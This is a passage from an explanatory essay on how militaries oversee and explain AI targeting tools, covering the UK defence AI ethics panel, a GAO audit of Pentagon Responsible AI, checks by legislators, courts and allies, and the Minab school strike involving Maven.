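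The card also mentions a library, closed to the public, that records past projects, the ethical concerns each raised and what the team did about them. An enemy could learn from a list of known weaknesses, so the ministry has a reason to protect the library. An enemy would probably gain less from the five questions, which the ministry's own partners have already put online.

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel brings in people from universities, industry and campaign groups. The Ministry of Defence states that the panel has no power to make decisions. Its original terms of reference (Ministry of Defence, 2020) allowed outside members to speak about defence AI in general but not to reveal discussions beyond what the ministry made public. The ministry didn't plan to publish the minutes, although it now does.

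Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reports that a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the panel had so far only commented on drafts. She said that in 90 minutes it "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the panel had met only eleven times since 2021. The eleventh meeting took place ten months after the tenth, and members again asked to meet more often. If every meeting had lasted 90 minutes, the panel would have spent about 16 hours on British defence AI in nearly five years.

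Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The organisation takes the change of name as a sign that ethics matters less, but what the new group is allowed to see and say would be better evidence.

### What auditors found at the Pentagon

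GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the US defence department applies "Responsible AI", its approach to putting its 2020 principles into practice. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so even the department lacked a complete list. GAO noted in 2025 that the department is exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies submit an inventory of their AI uses.

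Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. Four respondents said their project's requirements didn't match the department's six Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and the other three didn't know. Six had identified risks in operational use. All ten had taken at least one step towards the tenet on governance.

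The guidance therefore had some influence, but several projects didn't follow it closely. Eisner reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, partly excused this because some projects were at an early stage and the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The figures can't be extended to the other projects, because GAO didn't choose the ten to represent them. Even if it had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey also came before the January 2026 strategy, so it doesn't measure that strategy's effect on practice.

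Two responses bear directly on explainability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is hard to reconcile with the "traceable" principle, which calls for transparent and auditable data sources. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, which outsiders are least able to check.

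The Responsible AI Division, whose staff were meant to help, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured it. A council set up to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In that time, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought collaboration would have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

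GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed by email. Eisner reports that it had done neither by 22 October, though eight days was hardly enough time. The department's response to an older recommendation, to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, is more telling. A year after the department's August 2024 plan for doing so, GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had received no new information. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations like this one.

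The department's own inspector general works in a similar way. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) reviewed how that office governs and buys AI and made two recommendations. The inspector general confirmed that officials had carried out one and accepted their plan for the other. The public version is partly redacted.

The office responsible for the department's AI became harder to follow that autumn, when it changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website named only two leaders, fewer than earlier versions had. In November, spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI platform for intelligence and command. A former department official quoted by Vincent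 accepts that new leaders reorganise, but thinks the person in charge of Maven "isn't a minor detail". That seems right, because publishing the name would tell Congress and the troops who use Maven whom to ask, even though it wouldn't explain any of the platform's outputs.

### Legislators, judges and allies

Legislators have the strongest powers of any outside check, because they can call witnesses and withhold money, but they first have to know what to ask. Patel suggested starting from the yearly inventories of high-impact systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required, and publishing unclassified summaries. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026, so Congress may have to create the requirement itself, and it might not want to. Deeks points out that both parties see AI as essential to competition with China, which reduces their interest in slowing it down.

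Judges can examine secrets without releasing them, as the Vienna court could with Dun & Bradstreet's formula. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does this when it reviews requests to spy on people. If a request relies on an AI system, Deeks expects the court to ask what data the system was trained on and how often it is wrong. Patel isn't convinced that the court would ask unless Congress made the government disclose these facts. For one large programme, the court approves only the general rules, and the government used that programme to target nearly 300,000 people overseas in 2024 without individual orders. The court deals with surveillance, so it couldn't review a strike on a lorry.

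Allies can sometimes see what a country's own public cannot. An ally that supplies drone images for the launcher software can ask how the software uses them, and can stop supplying them if the answer is poor. This leverage comes from working together, and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board adds little to it. Each member country nominates one person from government, business, a university or civil society to the board. According to NATO, the leaders of its own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the six principles, while member countries can choose whether to use the board's advice.

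The board's main task is to develop a certification standard, which NATO (2023) planned to complete by the end of that year. This process standard covers how people develop a system, so it wouldn't by itself ensure that anyone can explain the system's outputs. NATO also instructed the board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly. The board is useful as a place to agree on common practice, but it has no power to investigate a national army's mistake.

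### One wrong alert

Suppose the strike on the lorry injures its driver. The software had given the lorry a launcher score of 0.9, and the analyst had under a minute to look at the image. The army has rules similar to JSP 936 and kept full logs, and the country's legislature has a committee cleared to see classified information.

| Person | What they would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Operator (the analyst) | The image and the score; later, that the mark was wrong, if someone tells the unit |
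| Commander | That the software and the analyst agreed; later, the investigators' findings |
| Legal reviewer | Before the software entered service, its intended use and test results; after the strike, only what the army passes on |
| Tester | That the score falls to 0.2 without the pipes, and that earlier tests used only desert footage |
| Legislative committee | A classified summary, if the army reports the strike or a member knows to ask about it |
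| Injured driver | That a missile hit the lorry, and perhaps that the army regrets it; probably not that software was involved |
| Public | Perhaps that a strike injured a civilian, and months later a version of the findings with parts removed |

The driver has the strongest claim to an explanation but learns the least about the cause, while the tester learns the most. The tester learns about the cause only if someone first discovers the mistake. If nobody does, everyone in the table except the driver is misled.

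Many wrong alerts never lead to a strike. At the UK ethics panel's December 2025 meeting, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that false information does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so he wanted attention on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. But the alerts that users correctly reject are also evidence of how often the software is wrong. If analysts reject nine wrong alerts for each one they accept, a committee that hears only about strikes will see at most a tenth of the software's errors. Panel members thought future doctrine could cover how to track the use of different AI systems in many small decisions, and how people checked them.

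The committee can ask useful questions without understanding the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires staff to re-examine how people control a system, and who is responsible for it, when its context of use changes. The committee could ask whether anyone did this when the unit moved from the desert to the city. The army could answer yes or no in public without helping an enemy disguise a launcher.

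Still, a driver who didn't know that software was involved wouldn't think to use the routes to redress that JSP 936 requires for AI.

### Whether secrecy protects troops or hides mistakes

Armies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The logs might show an enemy how to fool the software, where drones fly or which ally supplied the images. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, accepted a similar argument in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025), agreeing that the ministry could withhold parts of the armed forces' manual on rules of engagement from someone who had requested it. Secrecy can even help oversight, since officials may show more to a panel whose members can't repeat it.

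A strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Drone Wars UK, which attributes the strike to US Tomahawk missiles. The school stood next to a military medical site and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Satellite images showed the school's sports facilities and brightly painted walls.

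Drone Wars UK recounts a Bloomberg investigation based partly on anonymous officials. Planners had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had previously taken weeks or months. Some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir, which built Maven, says people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. It has since added a feature that looks again for signs that a target should be disqualified.

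If that account is right, staff were mistaken about what the system did. Clear documentation of whether Maven checked the age of its information might have prevented the mistake, without anyone needing to follow a neural network's computation. The "traceable" principle requires that kind of understanding. The account can't establish how much the AI contributed, because the Pentagon withheld the official findings, which would be the best evidence.

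The investigation began in March, and its results were still unreleased in July, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News, a site openly hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). An election is not a security reason for delay, so the account, if accurate, supports the suspicion that officials sometimes use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

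The arguments for secrecy are strongest for details of how a system works and where its data comes from, and much weaker for the number of wrong alerts, the general cause of a fatal mistake, or whether staff followed their own rules. Governments can separate the two kinds. Patel points out that Congress has required officials to review major rulings of the surveillance court for release, and that the public has learned from the released rulings how some secret programmes operate and whether agencies obeyed the law. Legislators could require the same review for investigations of strikes in which AI helped choose the target. They could also set the deadline in advance and let someone outside the chain of command decide which passages to remove.
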